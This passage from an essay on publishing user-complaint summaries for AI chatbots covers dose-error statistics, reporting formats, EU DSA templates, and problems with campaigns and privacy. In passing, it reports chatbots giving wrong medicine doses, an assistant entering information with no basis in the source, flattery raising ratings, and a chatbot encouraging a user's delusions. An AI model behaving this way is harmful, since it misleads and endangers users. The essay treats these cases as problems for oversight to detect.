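Wrong doses therefore make up three times as large a share of the complaints about Chatbot X. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* treats such a result as deserving attention only if there are at least three cases, the PRR is at least 2, the chi-squared value (a test of whether the difference could easily be chance) is at least 4, and the 95% confidence interval is entirely above 1. The result for Chatbot X easily meets these criteria, with a chi-squared value of about 30 and an interval from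 2.0 to 4.5.

This does not prove that Chatbot X gets doses wrong more often. This kind of analysis can suggest what to investigate, but *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* warns that it can't measure the real risk or establish a cause, because nobody knows how many people were exposed.

Usage data could change how Chatbot X's higher PRR is interpreted. If Chatbot X had 3 million conversations about medicines in those three months and the other chatbots had 9 million between them, both would have 10 complaints per million of these conversations. The higher PRR would then reflect what people use Chatbot X for.

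The ratio can also hide a problem. Suppose an outage brings in 4,000 more complaints about Chatbot X. Wrong doses now make up 30 of 5,000 complaints, or 0.6%, and the PRR falls from 3 to 0.6 although no answer has improved. If every chatbot got doses wrong equally often, the PRR could stay close to 1 however many people were harmed. A news story about Chatbot X and medicines could raise the PRR again by prompting more users to complain about wrong doses.

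When a PRR is high, somebody should therefore read the 30 complaints, request the chat logs and ask the chatbot the same questions. A company without its competitors' data can still use the method by comparing a new version of its product with the previous one.

### What each format can show

The complaints about Chatbot X could appear in a summary in at least five ways.

| Format | Example | What readers learn | Main weakness |
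|---|---|---|---|
| Rating totals | 84% of ratings were positive | Whether people liked the answers | Flattery can raise the score |
| Counts by category | 30 complaints about doses | Which problems people report most | The total may just follow usage |
| Counts with usage | 10 complaints per million conversations about medicines | Whether complaints are growing faster than use | Most failures may go unreported |
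| Coded comments with samples | 18 wrong units and 12 wrong ages, with examples | What went wrong | Takes work, and may identify people |
| Machine-readable tables | The same figures in a standard file | How companies compare | Companies may count differently |

Counts by category are easy to produce and fairly useful, but they can combine very different faults. *CAIA in Practice* (2026) sorted 58 comments from counsellors by which function of an AI assistant they concerned, and by whether they were positive or negative. In negative comments on the functions that extracted facts from clients' messages, counsellors reported that the assistant had left out crucial information and that it had "entered information with no basis in the message content". A count of negative comments would combine these two faults, which an engineer would probably fix in different ways.

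A feedback summary that includes usage figures needs to define clearly what it counts. In a trial of an AI agent for genetic analysis, 11 users submitted 96 pieces of feedback over 111 conversations, a ratio of 86%. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) warns that this is not a response rate, because users gave feedback once per analysis and one analysis could take several conversations. The trial also asked users for feedback, so the figure for a public chatbot is likely to be far lower.

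The most informative of these formats is coded comments, in which someone reads each comment and assigns it to a category. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) does this for over 107 comments on Hyperscribe, a medical scribe. The project team linked each comment to an investigation and sorted the comments by outcome, such as a software improvement or a feature request. Pratt and Tanjaya found very little public follow-up of this kind.

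But the categories can make serious problems look minor. Hyperscribe's "customer education" category covers cases where the software worked as designed and the clinician expected something else, so a company could use it to dismiss awkward complaints. Another category, for complex problems that needed more research, included a case in which one patient's data contaminated another's. A reader who saw only that category's total would miss perhaps the most alarming comment. A summary should therefore include the most serious comments and a random sample of the rest.

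### The EU's platform reports as a model

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, shows what machine-readable reporting could look like. It requires very large platforms and search engines to publish content moderation data twice a year. The European Commission says earlier reports used different file formats and categories, so it introduced a common template. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) now requires companies to publish their figures as CSV files, which any spreadsheet program can open.

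The first results were disappointing. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the reports of eight large social media platforms for the second half of 2025 and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness in all eight. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Some platforms reported figures that conflicted with those they gave to the EU's database of moderation decisions.

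A common file format doesn't guarantee sensible numbers. Companies also need a shared definition of a user, and the regulator's software should reject impossible values before publication. The format still let Trujillo and colleagues check the reports by computer, which would have been much harder with eight differently designed PDFs.

These rules will soon matter for chatbots. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the stricter duties (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The decision rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). It is not settled how far the duties extend to chats that don't search the web.

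Even if the DSA's categories cover everything, they fit chatbots badly. The law requires counts of things like removed posts, closed accounts and users' notices about content. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, that is dangerous but usually not illegal, and there is no post to remove, so complaints about it would probably not appear in these figures. The DSA is a good model for the schedule and file format of a feedback summary, but not for the categories. It also gives vetted researchers a right to request data on systemic risks, which could let them check whether a company sorts its complaints fairly.

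### The minimum a summary needs

A useful summary could fit in two pages and a spreadsheet. The table lists what it should contain and the closest existing rule.

| Content | Closest existing requirement |
|---|---|
| Product, versions, languages and period | DSA: fixed reporting periods, but not model versions |
| How people can send feedback, and any changes to this | EU Code of Practice: signatories must tell users how to report serious incidents |
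| Number of reports, and of people who sent them, for each problem | DSA: users' notices and complaints about content |
| Amount of use in the same categories | DSA: monthly users, but not what they use the service for |
| How the company sorted comments, and how often it made mistakes | DSA: accuracy of automated moderation, but not of sorting feedback |
| The most serious comments and a random sample | None |
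| What the company did about each problem, and how long it took | DSA: action on notices and complaints |
| Suspected campaigns and duplicates | None |

Neither these rules nor Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires a company to publish a general summary of user complaints. Article 72 does require providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data, and user feedback is an obvious source for it.

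The row on changes to feedback channels helps readers avoid mistaking a drop in complaints for a better product. A company can easily cause such a drop by moving its complaint button to a less visible place.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, also warns that overly broad reporting duties can overwhelm a system with poor data. That is a good argument against sending a regulator 10,000 separate complaints, but a much weaker one against sending a single table, especially if only the largest services have to produce it.

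### Silent groups, campaigns and privacy

People who send feedback are rarely typical of everyone who uses a product. Suppose a chatbot gives 50,000 wrong answers in English and 50,000 in Portuguese. If users complain about one in 1,000 of the wrong answers in English but only one in 10,000 of those in Portuguese, the company receives 50 complaints in English and five in Portuguese. It might wrongly conclude that the chatbot is ten times better in Portuguese. The best remedy is to ask a random sample of users in each language about their answers, whether or not they have complained.

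Averages can hide the preferences of minority groups, even in a well-run survey. This happened in a survey that Frik and colleagues cite, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with 21 language models. A summary should therefore give separate results for any group that is large enough.

Some people affected by an AI system can't complain because they don't know it was involved or have no account with the company. A rejected job applicant, for example, never sees the CV-screening software or its feedback button. Someone who has become delusional through using a chatbot may rate it highly, even though their family can see the problem. Companies should therefore accept reports from non-users, and regulators should ask charities that give advice what problems people bring to them.

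Organised campaigns cause the opposite problem, because a few hundred people who dislike a company, or work for its rival, can send thousands of complaints in a weekend. Deleting everything that looks coordinated would be a mistake, because similar messages may also come from 200 benefit claimants whom a charity has helped to report the same real fault. It is better to publish the total with and without the suspected campaign, and to judge the complaint by testing the product.

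Privacy limits how much detail a summary can include. One complaint from a small town about advice on HIV medicine could identify the person who sent it, even without a name. Companies can reword comments, ask permission before quoting them, and leave very small counts out of the public version. Regulators should still see those counts, since even a category with only two complaints may include reports of deaths.
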